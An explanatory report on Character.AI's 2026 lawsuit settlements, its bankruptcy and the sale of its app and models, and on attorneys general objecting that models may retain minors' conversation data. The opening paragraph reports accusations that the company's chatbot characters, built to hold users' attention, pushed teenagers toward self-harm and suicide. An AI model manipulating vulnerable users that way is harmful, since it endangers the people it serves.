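Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several lawsuits earlier in 2026 in which families accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. These are the best-known cases, and they ended without a verdict on whether training a character to hold a user's attention makes it a defective product.

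The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). After an auction, the company chose a bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition for the app, its brand and its AI models. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a license to some of the technology. The court hearing on both sales is scheduled for December 7 and 8, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

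Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block Character.AI's bankruptcy sale because of the sensitive conversations involved, and that by their count, minors hold 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts. Under the announced terms, the buyer gets the models but no accounts or associated data from users under 18. If the company trained the models on minors' conversations, excluding their accounts won't remove what the models learned. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had a right to the data.

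The company says the buyer will maintain its "high safety and privacy standards", but its announcement gives no details about training. The company expects to complete the sale around December 31, the day before New York's ban takes effect.
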